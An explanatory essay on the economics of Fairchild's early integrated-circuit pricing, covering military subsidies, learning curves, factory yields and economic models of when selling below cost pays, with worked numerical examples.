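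Chips also became easier to trust. Philco, another maker, connected 153 of its circuits in a ring that would stop if any one of them failed. The ring ran at room temperature and again at 75°C, for a total of two million element-hours, without a failure. Fairchild reported that MIT had tested its Apollo chips for over 50 million hours with no failures. An engineer who had rejected chips as unreliable in 1962 had good reason to change his mind by 1965, regardless of price.

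The chips on sale were also changing. The μL914 replaced ten components, while a general-purpose chip from Sprague, a components maker, replaced 31. An average price ignores this difference. Computer makers were also expanding, and would have wanted more logic circuits of some kind even if chip prices had stayed the same. They needed time to design new machines, so some 1966 orders were probably a response to 1964 prices.

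Supply had also limited sales. Some customers had been willing to buy at the old price but had to wait until Fairchild's yields improved, so the price cut did not cause all of the increase in sales.

Price and quantity also affect each other. Mowery argues that large military orders let chipmakers cut their costs enough to create strong commercial demand. In his account, the low price came largely from volume, most of which the government bought. Moore and Sanders instead credit Noyce's willingness to price ahead of costs. Both could be true, since the military orders came first and commercial buyers arrived when the price fell below the cost of parts. But Mowery's explanation would hold even if no company had ever sold a chip at a loss, so the growth in sales is weak evidence that below-cost pricing was necessary.

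### Military prices and transistor profits

If Fairchild did lose money on its cheap chips, it had two profitable businesses to cover the losses. One was selling chips to the military, which paid higher prices than Fairchild could get elsewhere. In the IEEE History Center's *Robert N. Noyce* (1975), Noyce said these prices helped to subsidise the work on commercial products, and he called the military a "stepping-stone" to the commercial computer market.

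Kvamme handled Fairchild's sales to Raytheon, which built the Apollo guidance computer. He recalled that a chip with two three-input gates sold for $9.90 for Apollo and 99 cents everywhere else.

Not all of the $8.91 difference was profit. The test readings that space customers required were expensive to collect, because Fairchild had to run each chip for long periods to expose weak ones and measure it before and after. Suppose that this added $4 to the cost of a chip, and that the gate itself cost $1.49 to make, so that Fairchild lost 50 cents on each one it sold for 99 cents. (These costs are invented.) An Apollo gate would then earn

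$9.90 − $1.49 − $4.00 = $4.41,

which would cover the loss on almost nine of the cheap ones.

Fairchild could charge military contractors more because they couldn't simply order the cheaper version. It came without the test records, and Fairchild had told Electronics (1964) that its industrial chips worked over a narrower range of temperatures. Spacecraft designers also kept using the same parts for a long time. Noyce thought engineers could almost have put the whole Apollo computer on one chip by the time it flew, but it still used Fairchild's first type of gate.

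Military buyers also paid high prices to companies other than Fairchild and for semiconductor devices other than chips. Slomovic cites Commerce Department data showing that in the middle and late 1950s they paid about twice as much per device as private buyers. Corrigan, who ran silicon transistors at Motorola in the early 1960s, found the military's demands so tiresome that he asked the finance department to separate out the costs of military work, to see whether it was worth doing. When his group saw that military profits were very high and everything else was only just breaking even, it told the accountants to put the numbers back together. "We don't want to know," he remembered saying. He thought this pattern lasted into the mid-1960s. His group made transistors, so his story doesn't prove that Motorola's chips followed the same pattern, but it shows how easily a company could run a break-even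 commercial business without looking at it closely.

Sanders was less enthusiastic about military work, calling the space programmes "not a great way to make money" because of the testing and paperwork. He said Tom Bay pushed Fairchild towards consumer goods and computers for that reason. But military and aerospace customers accounted for over 40% of Fairchild's business in 1966, as Kvamme remembered it and Sanders agreed. Although Fairchild is famous for opening up the commercial market, it depended on the military more than the average American chipmaker did, since government purchases were 27% of the industry's shipments that year.

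Transistor sales were the other source of money. Noyce said Fairchild developed chips with the profits from its basic business, selling transistors to commercial customers. An executive at the chipmaker General Instrument told Electronics World that the industry sold about $41 million of chips in 1964, compared with $685 million of other semiconductors. A company with a healthy share of the larger market could absorb quite a large loss on chips.

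Noyce was keen to distinguish these profits from government research money. He said the most that any military group contributed to Fairchild's laboratory was 4% of its research and development spending, mostly for special studies. The government's support came mainly through the prices it paid as a customer.

The owners of Fairchild's parent company gave up money on the cheap chips in the hope of making more later. Military and transistor profits meant they could do this without the company running out of cash, but it would be a little misleading to say that the military paid for the cheap chips. Raytheon would presumably have paid $9.90 even if Fairchild had never sold a gate for 99 cents, and Fairchild would have kept the extra profit.

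Military profits could not have covered losses on commercial chips for long. By Tilton's figures, the government spent almost $6 on chips for every dollar other buyers spent in 1964, $1.11 in 1966, and only 58 cents in 1968. A loss on each commercial chip that was easy to cover in 1964 would have been very hard to cover by 1968, when those chips were most of the market and had to cover their own costs.

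### TI and the Minuteman II

Texas Instruments relied even more heavily on the military, and Noyce believed this gave Fairchild an opportunity. In 1962 the Air Force wanted the Minuteman missile to fly further without losing payload or reliability. A new propulsion system would have been expensive to develop. The other option was to make the electronics lighter, and Autonetics proposed integrated circuits after considering two other ways to shrink them.

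Fairchild studied the programme and, in Noyce's words, "essentially did not bid on it". Noyce thought the schedule was impossible and that the Air Force was asking for circuits with features nobody had yet shown to work. TI took the contract.

Sanders remembered the same events less happily. He said TI had bid a type of circuit with capacitors on the chip, which were very difficult to make. It had divided a design for separate components into groups, hoping each group would fit on one chip. Fairchild tried hard to convince the customer that this was unreasonable, and failed. The programme ran late and was "horrendously expensive", but in Sanders's view it put Fairchild "in a trailing position". Noyce may have presented a lost argument as a choice. In both accounts, Fairchild was outside the biggest chip programme of the time. With idle furnaces and no missile deadline, it had good reason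 to look for commercial orders.

Noyce's claim that the contract used up TI's capacity is plausible. TI and Fairchild together sold about $20 million worth of chips in 1964, so TI alone sold less than that. If most of the $16 million that Autonetics spent in 1965 went to TI, Autonetics was buying nearly as much from TI as all of TI's customers had the year before, or possibly more. TI would have had little capacity left to compete with a 99-cent gate.

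The market TI left open was still small. Private buyers spent perhaps $22 million on chips in 1965, and $70 million in 1966. TI's absence was temporary. By 1969, Business Week ranked TI as the world's largest maker of integrated circuits, and described Fairchild as a former leader that had started declining three years earlier and had only recently begun to recover.

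## Why chips get cheaper as more are made

Noyce's low prices could pay off only if the cost of a chip followed them down. Aircraft engineers already had a formula for this, which chipmakers later borrowed. Johnstone (2017), in *Do Production Rates Really Matter*, a Lockheed Martin study of cost estimating, gives the usual form:

unit cost after Q units = first-unit cost × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, meaning all the units made since production began, and b measures how steeply unit cost falls as Q grows. Each time Q doubles, unit cost falls to 2^(−b) times its previous value. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.32, and 28%, the rate most often quoted for chips, corresponds to b = 0.47.

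If the first unit costs $100, the formula gives these costs:

| Units made | Cost at a 20% rate | Cost at a 28% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $80 | $72 |
| 4 | $64 | $52 |
| 1,000 | $10.80 | $3.80 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.17 | $0.14 |

A difference of eight percentage points in the learning rate becomes an eightfold difference in cost by the millionth unit. Doublings also get harder to achieve, because the first takes one extra unit and the twentieth takes more than half a million.

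Suppose a gate cost Fairchild $5 in May 1964 and the company needed to cut that to 99 cents, or 19.8% of the original cost. If cost fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, this would take 7.3 doublings (0.8^7.3 ≈ 0.198), so cumulative output would have to grow about 150 times. If cost fell 28% with each doubling, it would take 4.9 doublings, or about 30 times the output.

Output didn't grow nearly that fast. American firms had shipped very roughly 1.3 million circuits by mid-May 1964 and 9 million by November 1965, judging from Tilton's sales figures and the Air Force's unit counts and forecasts. That sevenfold rise would have cut a $5 cost to about $2.70 at a 20% learning rate, or $2 at 28%. Even at 28%, the cost wouldn't have reached 99 cents until the industry had shipped about 40 million circuits, around the end of 1966. Fairchild's real cost in 1964 may have been well under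 $5, and its output of simple gates may have grown faster than the industry's total. Still, practice alone probably couldn't have cut the cost by 80% in eighteen months.

### Where the savings came from at Fairchild

The smooth learning curve combines separate changes in the factory, some of which had little to do with practice. The table shows how these changes add up in the hypothetical factory from earlier, with its $140 wafers, leaving out overheads.

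| Change | Wafer cost per good circuit | Packaging and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 70 sites, 5% yield | $40.00 | $2.00 | $42.00 |
| Yield rises to 50% | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| One-inch wafers replace three-quarter-inch ones | $2.25 | $2.00 | $4.25 |
| Dies shrink to half the area | $0.80 | $2.00 | $2.80 |
| Plastic packages and Hong Kong assembly | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.00 |

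The 20-cent package cost and the assumption that a larger wafer costs no more to process are both guesses. Fairchild also didn't make the changes in this order.

Fairchild's biggest jump in yield, in 1963, came from epitaxy, which replaced the long diffusion that had been ruining wafers. Practice ought to help yield most, since workers get better at lining up masks and engineers learn how long to leave wafers in the furnace, but any chipmaker could have adopted epitaxy without having made many chips. The Computer History Museum's booklet *IC at fifty* dates the technique to 1960. In his IEEE History Center interview, Noyce said the old method left too much resistance in the collector, one of a transistor's three regions, and he didn't mention ruined wafers. If resistance was the main reason for the change, Fairchild got much of its cost saving as a side effect of making a better transistor.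 Experience may have helped a little, because engineers who had struggled with the long diffusion for two years knew which step they wanted to replace.

Moving to larger wafers depends mostly on investment, because the company has to pay for larger crystals and for equipment that can hold the new size. A one-inch wafer has 78% more area than a three-quarter-inch one, so the hypothetical factory gets about 124 sites per wafer instead of 70, and the same furnace run and masking steps produce more circuits.

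Shrinking the die lowers the cost per chip in two ways, because more dies fit on the wafer and each is less likely to contain a flaw. Ted Hoff, an early Intel engineer, used Moore's yield charts to explain what happens when a chip gets bigger instead. A wafer with room for 200 chips and a yield of 10% gives 20 good ones. If the chip's area doubles, fewer than 100 fit, and the yield drops to nearly 1%, since both halves have to work and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. That leaves about one good chip per wafer, at twenty times the cost. In the table, the yield starts at 50%, so halving the area raises it to about 71%, and the wafer gives about 176 good circuits, up from 62. A smaller die needs finer patterns and better masks, which Fairchild could partly develop through practice and partly buy.

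By this point, packaging makes up over 70% of the cost of the invented chip. Real chips were similar in the mid-1960s. Flamm (2004) notes in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that when Moore made his 1965 forecast, he took packaging to be the main cost of a chip, ahead of the silicon. Chip History's *Going Off-Shore* also puts most of the cost in assembly, and reports that Noyce sent two colleagues, Charlie Sporck and Julius Blank, to look into manufacturing in Hong Kong, where labour cost 12 cents an hour.

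Suppose a worker could assemble five circuits an hour. At an American wage of, say, $2 an hour, labour would cost 40 cents per circuit. At 12 cents an hour, it would cost about 2 cents, a saving of more than a third of the price of a 99-cent chip.

By the end of 1966 the Hong Kong plant had 5,000 employees, according to Fairchild manufacturing managers whom the Computer History Museum interviewed in 2007. Corrigan, who worked at Motorola until 1968, told the museum's evening panel that Motorola instead had a thousand people in a basement designing and building machines. He said he didn't go to Asia to consider assembly there until about 1966, and he thought cheap labour had given Fairchild "tremendous leverage".

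Plastic was cheaper than a metal can but not always as good. Kvamme remembered taking samples of Fairchild's epoxy-topped transistors to the computer maker Digital Equipment in 1964, with test data for each one. The customer tipped them onto his desk and beat them with his shoe until all the tops came off, then threw them out the window into a mill pond.

Moving assembly abroad cuts the wage bill once. The saving per chip doesn't grow as the company makes more, and a rival with no experience of making chips could have had it too. Electronics (1965) listed several American companies that had followed the Japanese radio makers to Hong Kong for cheap labour and components, export licences within hours, and regulations written in English. Volume did matter in one way, because a plant with thousands of workers is worth opening only for a company that expects large orders. But that depends on how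 much the company makes in a year, not on the total it has made since production began.

### Wright's aeroplanes and the 28% figure

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the first learning curve in 1936. He plotted the labour used to build each aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, the points formed a downward-sloping straight line. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of wartime bomber production, notes that Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Wright attributed the savings partly to workers becoming more proficient and being interrupted less often by changes. He also cited spreading machine set-up time over more aeroplanes and using less skilled workers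 as tooling improved. Mishina notes that Adam Smith gave nearly the same reasons in 1776 for why a large pin factory outperforms a small one.

According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an Air Force thesis from 1967, Wright's curve described the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, which makes it slightly different from the formula above. If that average falls as Q^(−b), the latest unit costs (1 − b) times the average, because the average still includes the expensive early units. At a 20% learning rate, the latest unit costs about 68% of the average. Moore and Sanders may have disagreed about start-up costs for a similar reason. A 99-cent price could be below the average cost of all the gates Fairchild had made and still cover the cost of the newest one.

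In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, turned Wright's curve into a theory of business. Baudin (2011), in *learning or experience curves*, credits its founder, Bruce Henderson, with extending the curve from labour to all of a product's costs, including bought-in parts. Henderson called this broader version the experience curve. Extending it was a big step, because total costs can fall much less than labour. On the B-17 bomber, labour hours per airframe fell by 89% between September 1941 and August 1944. But the price the government paid fell by only 40% between the first and last aeroplanes of the main production version, because materials made up most of the total cost.

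Noyce presented an experience curve for chips in the opening article of *Microelectronics* (1977), a special issue of Scientific American. By the early 1980s the usual figure was 28%, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave as typical of chip manufacture in *Electronics Technology* (1983).

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced the 28% figure to a 1974 Business Week article and a 1979 study by the US Commerce Department. The Commerce Department took yearly figures for 1964 to 1975 from a Morgan Stanley newsletter and compared the average inflation-adjusted price of all integrated circuits with the total number made. The 28% therefore describes prices, although people took it to describe costs. It also mixes simple gates with complicated chips, and their proportions changed over the period. A Federal Trade Commission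 study of digital circuits, using nine yearly observations from 1964 to 1972, found 24%.

### Measuring the curve for memory chips

Irwin and Klenow, two economists at the University of Chicago, had much better data. They studied DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory, from 1974 to 1992. The market research firm Dataquest gave them the average price and each company's shipments for every quarter. The data covered 32 companies and seven generations of chips, with capacities from about 4,000 bits to about 16 million. Irwin and Klenow left out companies such as IBM that made DRAM only for their own use.

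They had no figures for what the chips cost to make, so they worked backwards from prices. They assumed that each company chose how much to produce given what its rivals were producing, and that everyone sold at the same market price. In that case,

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ price elasticity).

With an elasticity of 1.8, the economists' main assumption, a company selling chips at $10 would have a cost of about $8.89 if it had 20% of the market and $9.72 if it had 5%. Cost in this equation means the marginal cost of making a chip today, minus the value of the future savings the company gets from the practice of making it. With this definition, the economists could include companies that were selling chips below their current marginal cost.

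This method addresses a weakness in the older estimates, which inferred costs directly from prices. The first company to launch a new memory chip can charge a large markup, which shrinks as competitors, as many as 20, enter the market. Prices then fall steeply even if costs stay the same, so the older estimates mistake some of the shrinking markup for learning. However, the method relies on a simple model of competition, chosen partly because nothing more realistic was workable. Using elasticities from 1.4 to 2.2 barely changed the average learning rate.

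The learning rate averaged 20%, and ranged from 10% to 27% across the generations. Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much companies gained from each other's output, which economists call a spillover. A chip made by a rival added about 0.3 as much to a company's experience as a chip it made itself, so its own output counted for roughly three times as much. Suppose a company has made 1 million chips and its rivals have made 9 million. It has the equivalent of

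1 + (0.3 × 9) = 3.7 million

chips of experience, and most of that comes from the rivals.

A company that cuts its price to gain production experience therefore can't keep all of the benefit. It learns more from each extra chip it makes than its rivals do, but they learn from it too. Foreign rivals learned as much as domestic ones, and Japanese companies, which many Americans then believed to be faster learners, learned at the same rate as everyone else.

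Experience with one generation of memory chip also seldom helped with the next, making a worthwhile difference in only two of the seven generations. If the same was true of logic chips in the 1960s, much of what Fairchild learned by making its old 99-cent gates would have been of little use for the newer families replacing them. But the comparison is loose, because a company that kept the same furnaces, masks and process for its next product would have had more to carry over than DRAM makers did.

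The 20% figure is for a whole chip. Slomovic gives a steeper curve for memory in the 1970s, with the price per bit falling 32% for each doubling. Such a gap usually arises because every new generation packs more bits onto a chip, so a bit gets cheaper even when the price of a chip stays the same.

### How factories raise their yields

The formula doesn't describe what people in the factory do. Most of their learning raises yield, the share of circuits that work. The Office of Technology Assessment said yield might start at a fraction of a percent. Companies seldom sold a new chip, except as samples, until yield reached about 10%, which could take a year. A mature product could pass 50%. Engineers had to find good settings by trial and error, because nobody fully understood the physics and chemistry of steps such as etching and diffusion.

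Slomovic notes that chipmakers guard their yields closely because yields show how profitable a product is. But she gives typical figures from around 1975 to 1981 for each stage of production.

| Stage | New product | Mature product |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers that survive processing | 70% | 80% |
| Circuits that pass the first electrical test | 20% | 40% |
| Circuits that survive assembly | 85% | 90% |
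| Circuits that pass the final test | 75% | 90% |
| Overall yield | 9% | 26% |

The overall yield nearly triples, and most of the gain comes at the first electrical test. The new product was an early memory chip and the mature one was a standard logic chip, so some of the difference comes from their designs.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, distinguish line yield, the share of wafers that get through the factory, from die yield, the share of circuits on those wafers that pass their tests. A manager can raise die yield by throwing out doubtful wafers early, which lowers line yield. This can still save money, because the factory stops working on wafers that would have produced no working circuits. Either yield figure can therefore mislead on its own.

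By the 1990s a chip took more than a hundred steps to make, and many relied on know-how that engineers couldn't fully write down or repeat on different equipment. This is a likely reason a company learns more from its own output than from a rival's. Sharing this know-how was easier within a company. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who compared yields on the same memory chip at plants in Germany and Vermont and passed improvements between them.

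Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that companies' yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them, not simply because the companies made more chips. A company lost some of what it had learned when it moved a new process from development to the factory. It did better if it had a separate development facility near the factory, with the same equipment in both. Introducing new processes also slowed learning on the old ones, because the company moved engineers off the old processes to fix problems with the new ones.

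A company that cuts its price to win orders gets more wafers for its engineers to examine. By this account, if it has no engineers to spare, it may learn little from the extra volume. Corrigan estimated that Fairchild had about a thousand people in research and development in Palo Alto in the mid-1960s, so it had more capacity for this work than most companies. But it was also developing several newer chip families, which would have needed some of the same people.

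### Whether volume is really the cause

It is hard to prove that making more chips lowers their cost, because cumulative output nearly always rises with time. As time passes, other people also invent better equipment, suppliers sell purer materials, and managers find cheaper ways to do things. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes a period in the 1970s when, every year, the industry more than doubled the total number of transistors ever made. If cumulative output doubles every year and cost falls 28% a year for reasons unrelated to output, a graph of cost against cumulative output will show a perfect 28% learning curve.

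A change in output growth can show which explanation is right. Suppose cumulative output starts to take two years to double instead of one. If cost depends on time, it still falls 28% a year, or 48% per doubling. If cost depends on cumulative output, it falls 28% per doubling, or only 15% a year.

To separate the effect of time from that of output, Irwin and Klenow added a steady yearly trend to their equations. The average learning rate hardly changed, at 18%, which suggests that output matters. But the rate fell to 1% for the chip that stored about one million bits and rose to 32% for the next generation. The data for those chips vary too little to distinguish the two effects. Irwin and Klenow also report that the economist Harald Gruber had found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for time and current output.

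The effect of scale is also hard to separate from that of total output, because a factory that produces a lot each month can divide up the work and keep its machines busy while building up a large total. Boeing's B-17 plant offers an unusual way to separate them, because its monthly output eventually fell after peaking at 362 aeroplanes in March 1944. The labour in each airframe reached its lowest point, 15,316 hours, that August. By December the plant was delivering only 100 aeroplanes a month, and the hours had risen to 21,357, even though its total output had kept growing. Some experience may have left with workers who moved to the newer B-29. But if total output were all that mattered, the hours should have kept falling.

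Mishina first fitted the ordinary learning curve to the B-17 figures and got a rate of 27.9%, close to the rate for chips. Accounting for monthly output and other features of the plant lowered the rate to about 18% in one version and nearly zero in another.

The causation may also run the other way, with lower prices raising output. Suppose Fairchild had cut its price from $5 to 99 cents while its costs stayed the same, and buyers had responded with an elasticity of 2, about the average for 1964 to 1966. The quantity sold would have risen about 25 times, or 4.7 doublings. If cumulative output rose in the same proportion, a plot of price against it would show a 29% fall per doubling. This would look like a learning curve, even though it came entirely from customers responding to a lower price. The Commerce Department got its 28% from this kind of comparison, beginning in 1964, the year Fairchild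 cut its price to $5.

Irwin and Klenow partly guarded against this by also using outside influences on the market, such as exchange rates and the number of computers built. The 20% average comes from estimates made this way and is better evidence than the 28%.

Flamm instead calculates how fast costs would fall without learning. In recent decades, a new generation of the equipment that prints patterns on silicon has typically arrived every three years, and each has halved the area a component needs. If yields and the cost of processing each unit of area stayed constant, the cost of a component would fall by 21% a year. Prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by about 30% a year from 1974 to 1995. Much of the long-run fall therefore seems to come from new equipment. The industry's growing sales helped pay for that equipment, so this part of the fall also depends partly on volume.

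Fairchild had adopted epitaxy and was setting up in Hong Kong in 1963, before it cut the price to $5, so the new commercial orders can't have caused either. Those orders could have helped Fairchild fill the Hong Kong plant and justify new masks and larger wafers, and they would have given its engineers more wafers to learn from. How much of the drop in cost came from these effects is unknown.

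## When it pays to sell below cost

If making more chips does lower their cost, a firm that sells one more unit today also makes its later units cheaper. It should count that saving when it sets today's price. Suppose the first unit of some product costs $10 to make, the second $9, the third $8 and so on, and the firm expects to make six. Together they will cost

10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = $45.

The firm gains $2 by accepting the first customer's offer of $7, even though that is $3 less than the unit costs to make. If it refuses, the next customer's unit becomes the first one made and costs $10, so the remaining five units cost 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = $40. Making all six would cost $45, so refusing the $7 order saves only $5.

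The economist Michael Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) models competing firms whose unit costs depend on how many units they have already made. If we ignore interest, a firm's total cost over time then depends on how many units it makes, not on when it makes them. An extra unit, whenever it is made, adds the cost of the last unit the firm will ever make, which is $5 in this example. From the first day, the firm should compare its price with that $5.

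This implies that a firm with steady demand should set one price at the start, below cost, and keep it as its cost falls. Fairchild's prices did fall, but it couldn't have started at a dollar in 1961 because it had too few working chips. Interest and competition, which the six-unit example leaves out, also make prices fall over time.

### The rule in symbols

With two periods, "now" and "later", the firm does best when

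marginal revenue now = c₁ − δ × s × q₂.

Marginal revenue is what the firm gains by selling one more unit. It is less than the price because the firm has to lower its price to everyone to sell that unit. On the right, c₁ is today's marginal cost, s is the amount that each unit made now takes off the cost of a later unit, q₂ is the number of units the firm will make later, and δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar received later. The right-hand side is the effective cost of a unit made now. Maloney (2001) derives the same rule in the lecture notes *Learning Curves and Cost* for a monopolist with any number of periods, where the firm subtracts the discounted saving in each period.

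If costs follow the usual learning-curve formula, s equals b × c₂ ÷ Q, where b is the steepness of the curve, c₂ is the later unit cost and Q is everything the firm has made by the end of the current period. Take a 20% learning rate, for which b is 0.32. A firm makes its second million chips this year, starting from a cost of $5, and next year it will make four million at $4. Each extra chip this year saves

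0.32 × $4 × 4 million ÷ 2 million = $2.56

next year, so the effective cost of a $5 chip is $2.44. If the firm had already made 20 million chips, the same calculation would give a saving of 26 cents. Forward pricing therefore suits young products with most of their output still ahead of them.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one firm sells a product in two periods. In the first period, it sells 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 80 to make. Each unit made in the first period lowers the cost of making a unit in the second by 1. The market is twice as large in the second period, so the firm sells 2(100 − p) units at a price of p. The firm does not discount second-period profit.

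A sole seller facing demand like this earns the most profit by pricing halfway between its cost and 100, the price at which nobody buys. This rule determines the second-period price. The table shows the results of five different first-period prices.

| First price | Units sold | First-period profit | Second-period cost | Second price | Second-period profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 70 | 85 | 450 | 550 |
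| 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | −300 | 50 | 75 | 1,250 | 950 |
| 60 | 40 | −800 | 40 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | −1,500 | 30 | 65 | 2,450 | 950 |

Suppose a chip costs 80 to make at first and no customer will pay more than 100. A firm that ignores learning charges 90, halfway between the two, and makes 550 in total. The best first price is 60. The firm loses 20 on each of 40 units, or 800, but its unit cost then falls to 40. It sells the next 60 units at 70 each for a profit of 1,800, which brings its total profit to 1,000.

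The rule gives the same answer. Making a unit in the first period lowers the cost of each of the 60 later units by 1, so its effective cost is 80 − 60 = 20. Marginal revenue at a price of 60 is also 20, because selling one more unit brings in about 60 but loses the firm about 40 through lower prices to other buyers. The price is three times the effective cost.

Over half of the gain from taking learning into account comes before the price drops below cost. Cutting the price from 90 to 80 raises total profit by 250 without a loss in either period. Cutting it from 80 to 60 adds another 200, but the firm has to cover an initial loss of 800. If it stopped at 70, it would lose only 300 at first and still make a total of 950.

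The firm may also be wrong to expect its cost to fall. If the cost stays at 80, the firm earns only 200 in the second period, whatever it charged in the first. Over both periods, it loses 600 if it charged 60 and makes 300 if it charged 90. Charging 60 instead of 90 earns the firm 450 more if the learning happens and 900 less if it doesn't, so 60 is the better of the two prices only if the odds of learning are better than two to one.

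### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose the factory can make only 10 units in the first period. At a price of 60, there are 40 buyers, but the firm can supply only 10 of them. It loses 200 on those sales, learns no more than it would have at 90, and ends with 250 in total. It would do better to charge 90 and make 550. Even if it could make 20 units, its best price would be 80, so it would have no reason to sell below cost. Fairchild was in roughly this position before 1963. Chip factories as a whole, though, have often had spare capacity. Irwin and Klenow cite trade association figures showing that the industry used between 43% and 78% of its wafer capacity from 1978 to 1992.

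A low price is also useless if it attracts no new customers. If ten customers would each pay up to 90 and no one else wanted the product at any price, the firm should charge 90 even if its factory had spare capacity.

Irwin and Klenow's formula linking price, market share and elasticity gives a simple test of how much demand matters. In their model, the price is below today's cost when

later saving ÷ today's cost > market share ÷ price elasticity.

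In the worked example, the saving is 60 on a cost of 80, or 75%. The firm has the whole market and the elasticity at a price of 60 is 1.5, so the threshold is 67% and selling below cost pays. Fairchild probably had about a quarter of the chip market in 1964. With an elasticity of 2, its threshold would have been a later saving of 12.5% of its cost at the time. The model assumes a single market price, which fits memory chips better than it fits Fairchild in 1964.

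If a rival with the same cost of 40 enters in the second period and undercuts the firm until the price is also 40, the firm earns nothing in that period and never recovers its 800. If it had expected this, it would have charged 90 at the start and kept its profit of 100.

The rival does much less harm if it learns less than the firm does. Suppose it made nothing in the first period and picks up 30% of the firm's learning, in line with the spillover that Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips. Its cost is then 80 − 12 = 68. The firm can charge just under 68, sell 64 units and earn 1,792, almost the 1,800 it would have earned alone. By the same arithmetic, charging less than cost in the first period still pays off as long as the rival picks up less than about 80% of the firm's learning. A rival that had also sold 40 units would be a much bigger threat, because the two firms' costs would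 be equal however little they learned from each other.

Discounting gradually weakens the case for selling below cost. If the firm has to borrow at 25% between the periods, a dollar earned later is worth 80 cents now, and the best first price rises to 70. If a later dollar is worth only 50 cents, the best first price is 80, which equals the cost. Without discounting, the best first price is also 80 if the second market is the same size as the first, or if the learning has only an even chance of happening, because each of these changes also halves the expected reward for an extra early unit.

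Slower learning has a similar effect. If each early unit takes only 0.5 off the later cost, the best first price is about 83.

It also matters whether the firm's own output causes the cost to fall. Suppose the second-period cost drops to 40 anyway, because a supplier brings out better equipment. The firm should then charge 90 at first, earning 100 and then 1,800. Charging 60 at first would reduce its total profit by 900. Fairchild's savings from epitaxy and from assembly in Hong Kong were largely of this kind. To the extent that they were coming anyway, Fairchild would have done better to wait for them before cutting its price.

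Fairchild may also have gone first to build later demand. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017), in *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition*, treat a price as an investment that can lower cost or raise demand later. An engineer who designed a 99-cent gate into a computer in 1965 would probably order more of them in 1966, and would have learned to trust chips. The firm can replace the saving s × q₂ in the rule with the profit it expects from such repeat orders, so a price below cost may pay even if the learning curve is flat.

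Early sales can also reduce later demand, though they don't in the example. A customer who buys a machine that lasts for years may not need another, and one who expects a price cut may wait for it. *The Learning Curve and Durable-Goods Production* analyses a monopolist selling durable goods over two periods, and finds that learning makes the firm sell less in the first period than it would with constant costs. If the product is expensive enough to make at first, learning even lowers the firm's total profit. Computer makers needed new gates for every machine, so these problems were less of a risk for Fairchild than for a company selling the machines.

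### When every firm is learning

A firm with rivals has a further reason to produce a lot early, because its lower cost changes what they do. Spence compared two models of this competition. In the open-loop model, each firm fixes its whole plan at the start and takes its rivals' plans as given. In the closed-loop model, each firm expects its rivals to adjust later to the costs everyone has reached by then.

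Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, give a formula that shows the effect in a market with two firms. Firm A's second-period profit is

((m + 2g × A's early output − g × B's early output) ÷ 3)²,

where m is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the starting cost, and g is how much each early unit takes off the later cost. Let m be 20 and g be 0.5. If both firms make 10 units early on, each earns about 69 in the second period. If A makes 20 instead, A earns 136 and B earns 44. A's gain comes partly from its own lower cost and partly from B, which cuts its output when it faces a cheaper competitor.

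The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had studied this motive in a similar two-period model in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance* (1983). In their model, output rises over time as costs fall if firms don't try to influence each other. If they do, output can fall instead, because a firm overproduces early to discourage its rivals and stops in the last period, when there is no later period to influence.

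If a little of each firm's learning spills over to the others, naive firms produce more because everyone's costs are lower, but strategic firms produce less because each sees that its extra output would also lower its rivals' costs. A chipmaker that expects competitors to pick up its methods therefore has less reason to cut its price for the sake of learning.

Fudenberg and Tirole also find that a monopolist learns more slowly than is best for society, because buyers get part of the benefit of a cheaper product. In the worked example, someone who counted the buyers' gains as well as the firm's would choose a first price well below 60.

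Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, consider two firms that compete on price for one sale after another. If a firm's chance of winning the next sale grows with its lead, both firms end up worse off than if learning had been impossible, although society as a whole is better off. The firms lose out because each cuts its price so much to get ahead that buyers get the benefit of learning.

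*The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1996) studies a market where no firm is large enough to affect the price, new firms can enter freely, and each firm learns only from its own output. Earlier models had suggested that competition among many firms couldn't last in such a market. If a firm can make any quantity at the same unit cost, the one that produces most learns most and can undersell everyone else. Petrakis and his colleagues assume instead that a firm's marginal cost rises as it makes more within one period, as in an ordinary textbook model, so many firms can coexist.

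In one of their numerical examples, the price is 8.76 in the first period and 6.78 in the second, while each firm's average cost falls from about 8.96 to 6.61. Each firm loses 0.48 in the first period and earns 0.53 in the second. At the example's discount factor of 0.9, that later profit is worth 0.48 at the start, so firms make no profit over their lifetimes. Newcomers stay out in the second period even though existing firms are profitable, because a firm with no experience would need a price of at least 8.94 to break even.

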